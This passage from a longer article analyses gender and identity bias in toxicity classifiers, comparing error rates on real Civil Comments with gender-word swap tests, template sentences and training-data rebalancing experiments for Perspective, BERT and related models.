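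The results by gender come from this rebalanced model. It correctly classified 90.0% of the non-toxic comments about women and 88.4% of those about men. For toxic comments, the figures were 73.7% for women and 75.1% for men. Subtracting these figures from 100% gives the error rates below, and the last three rows are calculated from the error rates and the number of test comments in each group.

| | Female-referenced | Male-referenced | Gap (points) |
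|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 10.0% (0.6) | 11.6% (0.7) | −1.6 |
| False negative rate | 26.3% (1.5) | 24.9% (2.1) | +1.4 |
| Flag rate | 18.8% | 21.4% | −2.6 |
| Precision | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0.0 |
| Toxic share of unflagged comments | 4.5% | 4.9% | −0.4 |

The figures in brackets show the spread between training runs. They are presumably standard deviations over five runs, as in the overall results for the same data, but *WILDS* does not define the spread for this breakdown.

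The gap in false positive rates is larger than the variation between runs. If the rates for women and men vary independently, the average gap over five runs has a standard error of about 0.4 points, a quarter of the gap. The 95% interval, which also allows for the limited number of test comments, is roughly −2.7 to −0.5 points. The gap in false negative rates could easily be noise. Variation between runs gives it a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the small number of toxic comments adds 2.6 points of uncertainty either way.

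A single training run gives weaker evidence. Under the same assumption, the false positive gap in one run has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so roughly one run in 25 would show no gap or a gap in the other direction.

The model wrongly flagged about 1,420 harmless comments about women and 1,400 about men. The totals are close because the test set has more comments about women, which offsets their lower error rate. At the error rate for comments about men, the model would have wrongly flagged about 230 more comments about women.

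### The flags are equally reliable for both genders

Precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, is 54.1% both for comments about women and for comments about men. Among the comments the model did not flag, 4.5% of those about women and 4.9% of those about men are toxic, a difference well within sampling error. So a moderator who knows only that the model flagged a comment has no reason to trust the flag more for one gender than for the other.

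The error rates still differ because the model flagged a larger share of the comments about men, and raters found a larger share of those comments toxic. If the error rates were equal, the difference in base rates would still produce about 1.0 of the 2.6 points in the flag-rate gap. The differences in error rates account for the other 1.6 points.

We would expect these figures from a classifier whose flags are equally likely to be correct for comments about men and comments about women, so the higher false positive rate for men is only weak evidence that the model is biased against text about men.

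### Comments that mention more than one group

When a comment mentions both women and men, *WILDS* counts it in both groups, which makes the gap look smaller. By Gupta and colleagues' counts, about a third of the harmless comments about women and 43% of those about men mention both. If the model wrongly flagged 10% to 12% of these shared comments, the gap between comments that mention only women and those that mention only men would be −2.8 to −2.3 points.

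Overlap with race could have the opposite effect. The model wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the harmless comments that mention Black or white people. If commenters write about "white men" more often than "white women", some of the apparent gender gap is due to mentions of race. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 27% of harmless comments that mention race and 9% of the rest, for both genders. To explain the whole gap, the share of comments that also mention race would have to be about nine percentage points higher among comments about men than among comments about women.

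That is a large difference, but a tester can check it by recomputing the gap without comments that mention race. The smaller overlaps are harder to study. *WILDS* warns that models may do badly on particular combinations of identities, and that the data has too few examples of many combinations for accurate estimates.

### Gender compared with race, religion and sexual orientation

The gender gap looks small compared with the rest of the WILDS results. The table below lists all eight identities from lowest to highest false positive rate. The base rates and precision are again calculated from the accuracies and group sizes.

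| Comments that mention | Base rate | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 9.4% | 7.4% (0.6) | 30.8% (2.0) | 49% |
| Women | 13.8% | 10.0% (0.6) | 26.3% (1.5) | 54% |
| Men | 15.4% | 11.6% (0.7) | 24.9% (2.1) | 54% |
| Other religions | 14.9% | 12.6% (0.9) | 28.0% (2.5) | 50% |
| Muslims | 23.3% | 19.3% (1.9) | 27.9% (2.6) | 53% |
| LGBTQ people | 27.5% | 24.0% (3.6) | 26.3% (4.0) | 54% |
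| White people | 28.2% | 26.6% (1.4) | 21.2% (1.7) | 54% |
| Black people | 31.5% | 27.8% (2.3) | 20.4% (2.2) | 57% |

This model flags 278 of every 1,000 harmless comments about Black people, compared with 116 about men and 100 about women. The rates for harmless comments about Muslims and about Christians differ by 11.9 percentage points, more than seven times the gender gap. Both differences are far larger than the variation between runs.

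The difference between the results for Black and white people is only 1.2 points, smaller than the standard deviation of 2.3 points in the results for Black people alone. So the model's problem with race seems to concern any mention of it, at least as far as this test can show. The benchmark has no group for comments that mention heterosexual people, so there is no matching comparison for sexual orientation.

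The false positive rates follow the base rates closely. Among the six groups other than women and men, each extra percentage point in the base rate goes with about 0.95 extra points in the false positive rate. The base rates for men and women differ by 1.6 points, so this pattern predicts a gender gap in false positive rates of about 1.5 points, close to the measured gap of 1.6. The gender gap in these results therefore needs no explanation beyond the difference in base rates.

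Six overlapping groups give only weak evidence of a trend, and these figures don't show what causes it. The model may have learnt to treat the mention of certain groups as a sign of toxicity, or non-toxic comments about those groups may more often be hostile enough to resemble toxic ones. Either would produce higher false positive rates for groups with higher base rates, and either would fit the fairly even precision in the last column.

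Comments about men have a higher false positive rate than comments about women and, if the difference is real, a lower false negative rate. A model produces this pattern when it gives all comments about one group slightly higher scores. For comments about Muslims, the average rates of both errors are higher than for either gender, though the difference in false negatives is within the noise. Higher scores alone would reduce false negatives, so the model may also be worse at telling toxic comments about Muslims from harmless ones, which changing the threshold for that group would not fix.

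### What Jigsaw found in Perspective

In 2019, Borkan and colleagues used their own threshold-free measures to test two versions of Jigsaw's Perspective classifier on Civil Comments. They tested the original release, TOXICITY@1, and the newest version at the time, TOXICITY@6, which Jigsaw had built with extra non-toxic training text to reduce false positives on words such as "gay".

In both versions, harmless comments that mention an identity tended to score too high. The researchers found the most bias towards toxicity for Black, gay or lesbian, and Jewish people, and the least for men, Christians and Asian people. Women appear in neither list. The researchers point out that this ordering matches which groups people often attack online.

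This is compatible with the WILDS result, where men have a higher false positive rate than women. Borkan and colleagues compare each group with all other comments, and a group can do well in that comparison but slightly worse than one other group. In the WILDS results, men have the third-lowest false positive rate of the eight identities. Christians have the lowest and Black people the highest, so the two studies agree on much of the ordering.

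They also agree that mentioning almost any identity raises the risk of a wrong flag. If about 11% of the WILDS test comments are toxic and the model caught about three quarters of those, its overall accuracy implies a false positive rate of roughly 8% across all test comments. The rates for comments that mention women and for comments that mention men are both higher than this, and only comments that mention Christians have a slightly lower rate.

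The two classifiers' results are less consistent for Jewish people. Jewish people are among the groups with the most bias in Perspective, but *WILDS* combines them with Hindus, Buddhists, atheists and others in an "other religions" group, whose false positive rate is only one percentage point above men's. Combining the groups may hide a higher rate for Jewish people, or the two classifiers may differ.

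Women are not on the list of least-affected groups, although they would belong there ahead of men if Perspective had followed the WILDS pattern exactly. The researchers may have named only a few examples, or Perspective may have treated women and men differently than the WILDS model did.

Their test on artificial sentences makes the second possibility more plausible. They filled simple templates with 50 identity terms, so sentences about different groups differed only in that term. The table shows how often a harmless sentence with another term got a higher toxicity score than a harmless sentence with "male" or "female", calculated from their Average Equality Gaps. A figure above 50% means sentences with the gender word tended to score lower than the others.

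| Term in the sentence | TOXICITY@1 | TOXICITY@6 |
|---|---|---|
| "female" | 52% | 63% |
| "male" | 61% | 75% |

Both versions gave the two gender words relatively low scores, but scored "male" lower than "female". This is the opposite of the WILDS result on real comments. The difference did not affect the ordering of harmless and toxic sentences, which both versions separated almost perfectly for both words. The templates measure the effect of two particular words, whereas real comments about women and men also differ in subject, tone and insults. A classifier could score "male" lower than "female" and still score real comments about men higher than those about women, if the comments about men contained more hostile language.

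The newer version showed limited improvement on real comments, so testing it only on the templates would have overstated its progress. It did better for most identities on comments of fewer than 100 characters, where the original had been most biased and where Jigsaw had added the most training text. There was no such improvement for Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no text. Borkan and colleagues found much less change across comments of all lengths. Vasserman's slides report "mixed results" on real data, after a "real improvement" on the artificial sentences.

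### Whether newer models show the same pattern

The Perspective versions and the DistilBERT model are now six or seven years old. More recent work on this data often doesn't show whether the gender pattern has lasted, partly because the benchmark's main measure is accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, one toxic and one non-toxic for each of the eight identities. In the WILDS results, the lowest average accuracy was 69.2%, on toxic comments about Christians. The results for women and men could change by several points without affecting the main measure.

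Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, used the same 16 groups to compare training methods. They kept DistilBERT fixed, trained only a simple classifier on top of it and measured how quickly the highest loss among the groups fell. Their method reached each target 8 to 11 times faster than the alternative. However, the lowest target was a loss of 0.64, only slightly better than the 0.69 (on the usual scale) of a model that gave every comment a 50% chance of being toxic. The experiment tests training speed and gives little evidence about how fair a well-trained classifier would be.

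Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, trained an older kind of classifier on the words and two-word phrases in each comment, with no pretrained language model. In one run, its accuracy was lowest on non-toxic comments about Black people, 56.0% of which it wrongly flagged. It also wrongly flagged 39.9% of non-toxic comments about Muslims.

Both rates are about twice those of the WILDS model, but the ratio between them is almost the same, at 1.4. The higher error rate for comments about Black people therefore appears in two different kinds of classifier, which suggests the pattern does not depend on DistilBERT alone. However, results from a word-based model are not evidence of how newer language models behave. Mansouri also does not single out either gender.

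Nakka (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Google Perspective API by Race and Gender*, found that Perspective's performance on uncivil speech towards American politicians differed significantly by both gender and race. Abuse aimed at a named politician may differ a great deal from news comments that mention women or men, so the finding does not confirm the WILDS gap, but it suggests that gender differences in Perspective persisted after the 2019 versions.

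These results don't settle whether current models still wrongly flag comments about men more often than comments about women. The evidence from real comments that they do relies heavily on one benchmark and one model, although Chen and colleagues also measured observed gaps in 2024, alongside the effects of swapping gender words. Anyone who runs a newer model on the WILDS test set can compute its gender gap with little extra work, because the test comments already have gender labels. The gap in percentage points may well shrink as models make fewer errors overall, so the ratio of the two error rates is also worth reporting. In the WILDS results, the false positive rate for comments about men was 1.16 times the rate for comments about women.

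### Some comments may be harder to classify

*WILDS* cautions that some of the differences between groups may come from the comments rather than the model. Raters may disagree more often about comments that mention a particular identity, which makes the majority label less reliable.

Training and testing a separate model on comments about each group can help show whether some groups' comments are harder to classify. If a model trained only on comments about men still did poorly at separating toxic comments from harmless ones, the comments themselves would probably be part of the reason. The researchers could not do this for every identity. For example, fewer than 4% of the training comments mention Black people, which is too few to train an accurate model.

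The check is more practical for gender. Gupta and colleagues counted about 33,000 comments in the training data that mention women and 26,000 that mention men, roughly three times as many as mention Black people. A fair test would use the same number of comments for each gender and compare the two models by AUC, which does not depend on base rates.

An easier check uses the raters' original answers. A tester can recompute the false positive rates using only comments that almost no rater found toxic, leaving out borderline comments that are also labeled non-toxic. If the gap between comments about men and comments about women disappears, the model's extra errors on comments about men are concentrated in borderline cases. If the gap remains, disagreement among the raters is unlikely to be the main cause.

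## Scores when only the gender words are changed

Real comments about women and men differ in much more than gender, so error rates on them cannot show how the gender words themselves affect a classifier's scores. To isolate that effect, a tester can change "he" to "she" or "man" to "woman" in a sentence and score both versions. The female version usually gets a slightly higher toxicity score, even though classifiers flag a larger share of the real comments about men.

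The swap gap is the rate for the female versions of a set of comments minus the rate for the male versions. The observed gap is the same difference for unaltered comments, where the two groups consist of different texts.

### Sentences that users typed into Perspective

In 2017, people began typing short descriptions of themselves into Perspective. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, found that sentences describing the speaker as black, gay or disabled got high toxicity scores, according to Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017). The scores below come from the AI Incident Database's *High-Toxicity Assessed on Text Involving Women and Minority Groups*.

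| Sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| "I am a man" | 20% |
| "I am a man who is deaf" | 70% |
| "I am a person who is deaf" | 74% |
| "I am a woman who is deaf" | 77% |
| "I am a gay black woman" | 87% |

The three sentences about deafness are the only ones that differ just in the gender word. Changing "man" to "woman" raised the score by 7 points, and the version with "person" scored about halfway between the two. Adding "who is deaf" to "I am a man" raised the score by 50 points, so changing the gender word had a much smaller effect than mentioning deafness.

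The press paid more attention to the contrast between "I am a gay black woman" and "I am a man", which Engadget and Roberts (2017), in *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, both reported. Those sentences also differ in race and sexual orientation, and Engadget gives no score for "I am a woman", so the 67-point difference is weak evidence of a gender gap. The same problem affects a later pair in AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google*, where a sentence scored 32% when it began "As a Black woman" and 3% when it began "As a French man".

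A difference of a few points can change a decision if the two scores fall on either side of a threshold. *The Google Perspective API and minority discrimination* used a threshold of 0.7, which it describes as Perspective's own recommendation. A site using that threshold would flag the deaf woman's sentence, while the deaf man's would score right at the threshold.

Some sentences with female words scored low. Motherboard's *Google's Anti-Bullying AI Mistakes Civility for Decency* (2017) reports a score of only 4% for "Women are not as smart as men". First names made little difference. ConceptNet's *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google* reports 4% for "Hello, my name is Emily" and similar scores for "Susan" and "Paul". The effect of a gender word therefore seems to depend on the rest of the sentence.

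Jigsaw told Engadget that Perspective was a work in progress and that it expected false positives. The model had done well on Jigsaw's test data before users found the problem, according to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, so overall accuracy had not revealed it. By the time of *The Google Perspective API and minority discrimination*, written in 2021 or later, most of the sentences in Engadget's article no longer triggered the classifier.

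The users picked sentences they expected to expose a fault. Engadget's reporter, for example, tried to represent the people social media sites seemed to censor most. A few such sentences can show that a problem exists, but not how often it affects ordinary comments.

### Templates that differ in one word

Researchers can compare terms more systematically by putting many of them into the same sentence templates. The template set that Borkan and colleagues used to test Perspective contains 77,000 sentences, about 1,500 for each of its 50 identity terms, and half of the sentences are toxic. Each sentence is simple enough to be clearly toxic or clearly harmless whichever term it contains, so researchers don't need raters to label it.

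Both versions of Perspective tended to give harmless sentences lower scores with "male" than with "female". The newer version also tended to score toxic sentences lower with "male", with Average Equality Gaps of −0.12 for "male" and −0.06 for "female".

In the newer version, harmless sentences with either word scored lower, relative to sentences with the other terms, than they did in the older version. But the difference between the two words' Average Equality Gaps did not shrink, going from about 0.10 to 0.12.

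The template sentences are so easy to classify that a small shift in score seldom causes an error at a sensible threshold. The same shift could cause more errors in real comments, where many scores are close to the threshold.

A classifier might also treat "male" and "female" differently from "he" and "she", or from "husband" and "wife". Borkan and colleagues warn that template tests work best for finding large faults tied to particular terms and may not predict results on real text.

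Template results can differ even between closely related models. Czarnowska and colleagues put typically female and typically male names into the same templates and scored them with two sentiment classifiers, which judge whether text is positive or negative. Both used the same underlying language model. Scores for female and male names did not differ significantly in the classifier with two categories (p = 0.87), but they did in the one with an added neutral category (p = 0.000003).

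### Female and male versions of real comments

Chen and colleagues applied the swap to real comments and measured the observed gap with the same models and test set. They trained two language models, BERT and ALBERT, five times each on 42,523 Civil Comments about women or men, and tested them on another 5,448 comments.

The software package gender-bender produced the swapped versions by replacing gendered words with their counterparts. Each comment has a female and a male version, one of which is the original, and both carry the label the raters gave the original. The female and male sets therefore have the same topics and the same base rate.

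Chen and colleagues compare the models' decisions in both tests, so the two gaps are directly comparable. This is unusual. In the survey by Czarnowska and colleagues, all six published measures for altered sentences used scores, while 13 of the 16 for real groups used decisions. However, when decisions are compared, a swap counts only if it moves a comment across the threshold.

The table gives the results, female minus male in percentage points, for models without bias reduction. The figures in brackets show the variation between training runs.

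| | BERT, observed gap | BERT, swap gap | ALBERT, observed gap | ALBERT, swap gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged | −2.79 (0.28) | +0.89 (0.10) | −2.73 (0.42) | +0.42 (0.21) |
| Toxic comments caught | −2.77 (0.67) | +2.33 (1.06) | −4.60 (3.65) | +1.90 (1.37) |
| Non-toxic comments passed | +1.28 (0.30) | −0.73 (0.11) | +1.21 (0.45) | −0.25 (0.08) |

On real comments, BERT flagged a smaller share of the comments about women, among both the toxic and the harmless ones. Its false positive rate was 1.28 points lower for women. *WILDS* also reports a lower false positive rate for women, by 1.6 points.

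When Chen and colleagues changed only the gender words, all three gaps reversed direction. BERT flagged the female versions more often than the male versions of the same comments. It caught 2.33 percentage points more of the toxic comments in their female versions, but also wrongly flagged 0.73 points more of the harmless ones.

ALBERT's gaps have the same signs in all six comparisons. Its swap gap in flag rates is half as large as BERT's, so the direction of the gap seems more dependable than its size.

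BERT's swap gap on comments is small. The model flagged about 48 more of the 5,448 test comments in their female versions than in their male versions. If the test set has the same share of toxic comments as the training set, about 14 of those 48 were toxic and the rest were harmless comments flagged by mistake.

This small difference is still unlikely to be chance, because the two versions of each comment differ only in their gender words, so only comments whose decision changes add noise. Sampling error could plausibly explain a net difference of 48 comments only if the swap changed the decision on more than 600, counting changes in both directions. The result for toxic comments is less certain, because about 50 changed decisions would be enough for chance to explain the net difference of 14.

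The observed gaps compare separate groups of comments, so they are less precise. The gap of −2.79 in flag rates is too large to attribute to sampling error. The gap in toxic comments caught could easily be noise, because the test set has few toxic comments. The false positive gap of −1.28 would also be inconclusive on its own, though the larger *WILDS* test shows a gap in the same direction.

### How both gaps can be real

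In an invented example, raters find the comment "He lied to voters again, and he should resign" harmless. The classifier scores it 0.48, below the toxicity threshold of 0.5. When "he" is changed to "she", the score is 0.52, above the threshold.

The test on real comments counts this comment once, as a harmless comment about men that the classifier correctly labels non-toxic. The tester never scores the version with "she". Other harmless comments about men may score above 0.5 because they are angrier or contain more insults, and the false positive rate for men depends on how many do.

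The swap test scores each comment in a male and a female version. If the classifier flags only the female version of a non-toxic comment, the false positive rate rises for female comments and stays the same for male ones. Even if comments about men are angrier in general, this doesn't affect the comparison, because each one also appears in an equally angry female version.

The two gaps can have opposite signs, as in this made-up population. Suppose harmless comments are either calm or heated, and the classifier wrongly flags them at these rates.

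| | With female words | With male words |
|---|---|---|
| Calm comments | 3% | 2% |
| Heated comments | 32% | 30% |

Female words raise the false positive rate for both heated and calm comments. But if 30% of the harmless comments about men are heated, compared with 20% of those about women, the false positive rate on real comments is 8.8% for women and 10.4% for men, an observed gap of −1.6 points. With equal numbers of comments about each gender, a swap test would give 10.25% for the female versions and 9.0% for the male versions, a swap gap of +1.25 points. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

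The BERT results give a rough estimate of how much the rest of the comment affects the gap. If a swap has the same average effect on comments about women and comments about men, the observed gap is the swap gap plus the effect of everything else. For the flag rate, the observed gap is −2.8 points and the swap gap is +0.9, so everything else would contribute −3.7 points. That means that if all the comments used the same gender's words, BERT would flag the ones originally about women 3.7 points less often. The female words offset about a quarter of that difference.

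Of the 3.7 points, the difference in base rates explains about 1.3, which is the gap calculated earlier for a classifier with equal error rates on these comments. The remaining 2.4 points could come from differences in topic or tone, or from names, job titles and other hints of gender that the package did not change.

Chen and colleagues show the role of such hints in a simpler model, trained to guess people's occupations from the words in their online biographies. The model adds up a weight for each word, so the researchers could set the weights of "he", "she" and similar words to zero. The swap gap then disappeared for every occupation, since the model ignored the only words that change. But the observed gap remained for most occupations, because other words in the biographies still differed between women and men.

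With its normal weights, this model correctly identified female pastors 1.3 percentage points more often than male pastors. But changing the gender words in pastors' biographies from male to female made it 8.8 points less likely to identify them correctly. So the two measures can also show gaps in opposite directions on tasks other than toxicity and datasets other than Civil Comments.

Site operators need the observed gap to tell whether they delete more harmless comments about men, since their users post real comments, not swapped ones. The swap gap is the one developers need if they want to know whether the classifier scores two comments differently when only the gender words differ.

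### Objections to swapping words

Automatic swaps can produce bad grammar or nonsense. "Her" can become "his" or "him", for example, and the wrong choice turns "I met her" into "I met his". For the biographies, Chen and colleagues chose between the two using software that identifies parts of speech. If a classifier reacts to these errors, they may cause some of the swap gap.

Clumsy wording in the altered texts is unlikely to explain the gap in Civil Comments. About 59% of the comments are about women, so most of the altered texts are male versions. If clumsy wording raised scores, it would mostly raise them for male versions, making the swap gap negative. If it lowered scores, it could produce a positive gap, but BERT would have to flag altered texts about five percentage points less often than originals to create a gap of 0.89. That would be a very large effect when only 11% of the comments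 are toxic. A tester can check this by computing the swap gap separately for comments originally about women and comments originally about men, because an effect of editing would push the two results in opposite directions.

Insults are harder to swap because many apply mainly to one gender. One example is the real comment quoted earlier, "This bitch is nuts. Who would read a book by a woman." If the software changes only "woman", it leaves an insult normally aimed at women. If it also replaces "bitch" with an insult for men, the new word may be milder or rarer, so the swap may change the strength of the insult as well as the gender.

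Chen and colleagues don't report results with comments containing gendered insults removed, so these insults may account for part of the 2.33-point gap in toxic comments caught. They are less likely to explain the gap on harmless comments, since presumably few of those contain them. Harmless comments contribute nearly three quarters of the total swap gap in flag rates. A tester can check the effect of gendered insults by leaving out every comment that contains one and seeing whether the gap remains.

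Sometimes swapping the gender words changes the meaning of a comment but leaves it grammatical. "Who would read a book by a man" is an odd remark, while the original, about a woman, repeats a familiar prejudice. Raters might find the male version less toxic, in which case a classifier would be right to give it a lower score. The swap gaps in error rates depend on the assumption that the raters' label for the original also fits the altered version.

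The gap in flag rates does not use the labels, but it has a related weakness, because some differences in decisions may be justified. The best remedy is to have people rate a sample of the altered comments without seeing the originals. The tester can then drop pairs whose labels differ. If that is too expensive, the tester can limit the comparison to comments where gender is incidental, such as a complaint about a driver.

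Comments that mention both women and men cause another problem, because swapping their gender words doesn't produce a female version and a male version. "He left her" becomes "She left him", which still mentions both and only changes who left whom. Chen and colleagues' strict selection rule removes many such comments, but a comment that every rater tagged as female and 40% tagged as male would still pass. Chen and colleagues suspect that these mixed comments interfered with some of their attempts to reduce bias.

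Unlike the observed gap, the swap gap stayed about the same whether raters agreed strongly or weakly on a comment's gender. This is mildly reassuring, but raters can all agree that a comment mentions a woman even if it also mentions a man. A more convincing test would recompute the swap gap using only comments whose gender words are all female or all male.

Swaps can also change too little, because a fixed list of words may miss some references to gender, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A comment about Hillary Clinton is still recognisably about a woman after "she" becomes "he". If her name affects the classifier's score, the swap gap will understate the effect of gender as a whole. Replacing names as well would help with private individuals, but replacing a politician's name would also change who the comment is about.

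### Gender-neutral wording

A swap gap cannot show whether female words raise the score or male words lower it. Scoring a third, gender-neutral version of each sentence can help separate the two effects. In the 2017 sentences about deafness, the version with "person" scored 4 points above "man" and 3 points below "woman", which suggests that both effects contribute.

Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany (2023), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, tested neutral wording more thoroughly, using classifiers trained on three collections of abusive tweets, none of them from Jigsaw. Because the tweets contained little neutral language, the researchers used software to rewrite 60% of those it could make neutral, such as by changing "she" to "they" and "actress" to "actor". They then tested the classifiers on 3,006 template sentences, divided equally among those with female, male and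 neutral words, such as "sister", "brother" and "sibling".

The table uses two of the threshold-free measures described earlier to compare each group's sentences with those of the other two groups. A low BPSN AUC points to false positives and a low BNSP AUC to missed abuse.

| Training data | Measure | Female | Male | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate Speech | BPSN AUC | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
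| Hate Speech | BNSP AUC | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| HateSpeech & Offensive | BPSN AUC | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| HateSpeech & Offensive | BNSP AUC | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Abusive Tweets | BPSN AUC | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Abusive Tweets | BNSP AUC | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The classifiers trained on the first two collections scored neutral wording almost exactly like male wording. Harmless sentences with female words were the most likely to score too high, and abusive sentences with male or neutral words were the most likely to score too low. This suggests that female words raised the scores, while male words barely changed them. The classifier trained on Abusive Tweets, by far the largest collection, showed almost no difference between female, male and neutral wording.

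The Hate Speech collection may exaggerate the effect for women. A fifth of its tweets are examples of sexism, so a classifier trained on it can easily learn to associate female words with abuse. In Civil Comments, by contrast, comments about men are slightly more toxic than comments about women.

Sobhani and colleagues looked for an explanation in the word vectors their classifiers used, which represent words as lists of numbers learnt from other text. Most of the neutral words they examined, including "parent", "child" and "spouse", were closer to "he" than to "she", although "they" and "kid" were slightly closer to "she". Some of the neutral terms, such as "nibling" for a niece or nephew and "pibling" for an aunt or uncle, are also so rare that a classifier may barely have seen them in training.

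The classifiers also caught only 37% to 48% of the abusive sentences in the templates. The researchers did not check whether the labels still fit the rewritten training tweets, although a sexist tweet may no longer be abusive once it stops referring to women. A tester working with Civil Comments could avoid the rare words by using "they", "person" and "parent" in the neutral versions, and ask raters to check a sample of the results.

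## Testing whether the training data or the pretrained model causes the gap

Most recent toxicity classifiers learn in two stages. In pretraining, a language model such as BERT learns to predict missing words in a large body of general text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on labelled comments to score toxicity. If the classifier gives a sentence a higher score with "she" than with "he", it may have learnt to do so from the labelled comments or from the general text.

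The cause of the gap affects what developers can do about it. They can edit the comments they use for fine-tuning, but few can afford to pretrain a new language model. Experiments on words such as "gay" show that both pretraining and fine-tuning can contribute to a gap. The published experiments on gender leave the question open, partly because several report the size of a gap but not its direction.

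### Adding harmless examples of identity words

Dixon and colleagues tested the effect of the labelled comments. They listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each appears in toxic comments and in all comments in the Wikipedia Talk data. The table shows some of their figures. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that 9.6% of the training comments are toxic, as in the test set.

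| Term | Toxic comments that contain it | All comments that contain it | Toxic share of comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 3% | 0.5% | about 58% |
| "queer" | 0.30% | 0.06% | about 48% |
| "homosexual" | 0.80% | 0.20% | about 38% |
| "muslim" | 0.20% | 0.10% | about 19% |
| "white" | 0.90% | 0.70% | about 12% |
| "black" | 0.70% | 0.60% | about 11% |
| "bisexual" | 0.01% | 0.03% | about 3% |

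If more than half of the comments with "gay" are toxic, a classifier that treats the word as a sign of toxicity will be right more often than not, so training does little to correct it. To test this explanation, the researchers changed the data and kept the model the same. For the terms that appeared most disproportionately in toxic comments, they added passages from Wikipedia articles containing the term until the toxic share of texts with that term matched that of the whole collection. They balanced short and long texts separately, because toxic comments tend to be short and their model was sensitive to length. They assumed the added passages were non-toxic, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were.

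The fix added only 4,620 passages, making the training data 3.6% larger. As a control, the researchers trained another version of the classifier with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles, to check whether any extra text would have helped. They trained each version ten times and tested it on template sentences such as "I am gay".

Their main measure is the false positive equality difference. It compares the false positive rate for each term *t* with the rate for all the template sentences together, and adds up the differences without their signs:

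false positive equality difference = Σ | FPR − FPR*ₜ* |

If the overall rate were 10% and two terms had rates of 30% and 5%, the score would be 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. A classifier would score zero if its rate for every term equaled the overall rate.

| Training data | Equality difference, false positives | Equality difference, false negatives | AUC on real comments | AUC on template sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
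| Original | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| With random passages | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| With identity-term passages | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

The false positive figure fell by 29% with the chosen passages and rose slightly with the random ones, while performance on real comments barely changed. Since the versions differed only in their training data, this is good evidence that the data caused part of the problem.

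The published totals presumably add up all ten training runs, because the sum for one model with about 50 terms cannot exceed about 50. If so, the typical term's false positive rate was about 15 percentage points away from the overall rate in the original model and still 10 or 11 points away after the fix, so most of the difference between terms remained.

Some of the bias may come from a term's similarity to other terms. In a chart of the original model's false positive rates, "bisexual" comes second of 50 terms, which appear to be ordered from highest to lowest. Yet only about 40 training comments contained the word, and perhaps one of those was toxic, so the classifier can't have learnt to penalise "bisexual" from its toxic uses. It may have treated the word like "gay" and "lesbian", which appear in similar sentences.

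Google gives a simpler explanation for the same problem in Perspective, which is that the training data had too few harmless comments with identity terms. It reached this conclusion from a second audit of the data, after users had found the high scores. Most comments with terms for race, religion and gender were labelled toxic, and the auditors judged those labels correct. But in Dixon and colleagues' figures, "gay" is the only term that clearly appears in more toxic comments than harmless ones. About a fifth of the comments with "muslim" are toxic, and the share for "black" and "white" is barely above average. Google may be describing a different version of the training data, or generalising from the worst terms.

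Neither source gives the toxic share for "woman", "man", "she" or "he", but Dixon and colleagues tested "female" and "male". In the chart, "female" is tenth and "male" twelfth, the same order as in the swap tests. The equality difference is a sum over all the terms, so it can't show whether the extra passages changed the gap between these two.

### Why base rates do not explain the swap gap

In swap tests, changing "he" to "she" tends to raise a comment's toxicity score. The base rates in Civil Comments predict the opposite. The base rate of toxicity is slightly higher for comments about men, so if gender words worked the way "gay" does, a classifier would learn to penalise male words slightly, and the swap would lower the score. The difference in base rates can help explain why classifiers flag more of the real comments about men.

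This only rules out the simplest version of the training-data explanation. A classifier learns whatever combination of words best predicts the labels, not just gender words, so the score it gives "she" depends on how much more or less toxic comments with "she" are than otherwise similar comments with "he". Comments about men could be less toxic than similar comments about women even if the data contains more toxic comments about men overall, as in this invented example.

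| | Toxic share, about women | Toxic share, about men |
|---|---|---|
| Calm comments | 5% | 4% |
| Heated comments | 45% | 42% |
| All comments, if 20% of those about women and 30% of those about men are heated | 13.0% | 15.4% |

A classifier that learnt these shares perfectly would score the female version of every comment higher than the male version, but would still give real comments about men higher scores on average. The training data alone could therefore produce both gaps, without any effect from pretraining.

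Civil Comments may have this structure. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (Elsafoury and Katsigiannis, 2023) lists the ten most common nouns and adjectives in toxic and non-toxic comments about each group. For men, "stupid", "racist" and "black" are on the toxic list but not the non-toxic one. For women, the words found only on the toxic list are "white", "sexual" and "sex". If words like "stupid" and "racist" account for much of the toxicity in comments about men, the classifier has less reason to associate toxicity with "he" or "man". But ten-word lists are weak evidence, and they don't show how often the words occur.

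Reichert and colleagues show that the mix of training comments can strongly affect error rates. They trained a small neural network, with no pretrained language model, on Civil Comments. It wrongly flagged 3% of harmless comments that mention an identity and 1% of those that don't. They then rebalanced the data, partly with generated text, so that half of the comments were toxic and half mentioned an identity. The two rates rose to 11% and 6%, so the ratio between them fell but the difference grew from two percentage points to five.

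They also varied one kind of comment at a time. As they added toxic comments about identities, the two false positive rates converged, met at 10,000 such comments and then diverged again. So the number of toxic examples could change the size of the gap even when the model stayed the same. They don't report results for women and men separately, so the effect may be smaller for gender words than for other identity words.

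### Particular words, comment length and insults

A base rate for comments about women averages over different words. "She" may appear mostly in stories about one person, while "women" appears in generalisations, which are more likely to offend. The toxic shares for "he" and "men" may differ in the same way, but not necessarily by the same amount. A swap test changes all of these words at once, and its result depends heavily on the most common ones. A tester can repeat Dixon and colleagues' count for pairs such as "she" and "he" or "women" and "men", which takes a few lines of code and no new labels. If "she" had a higher toxic share than "he", the conflict with the base rates would largely disappear.

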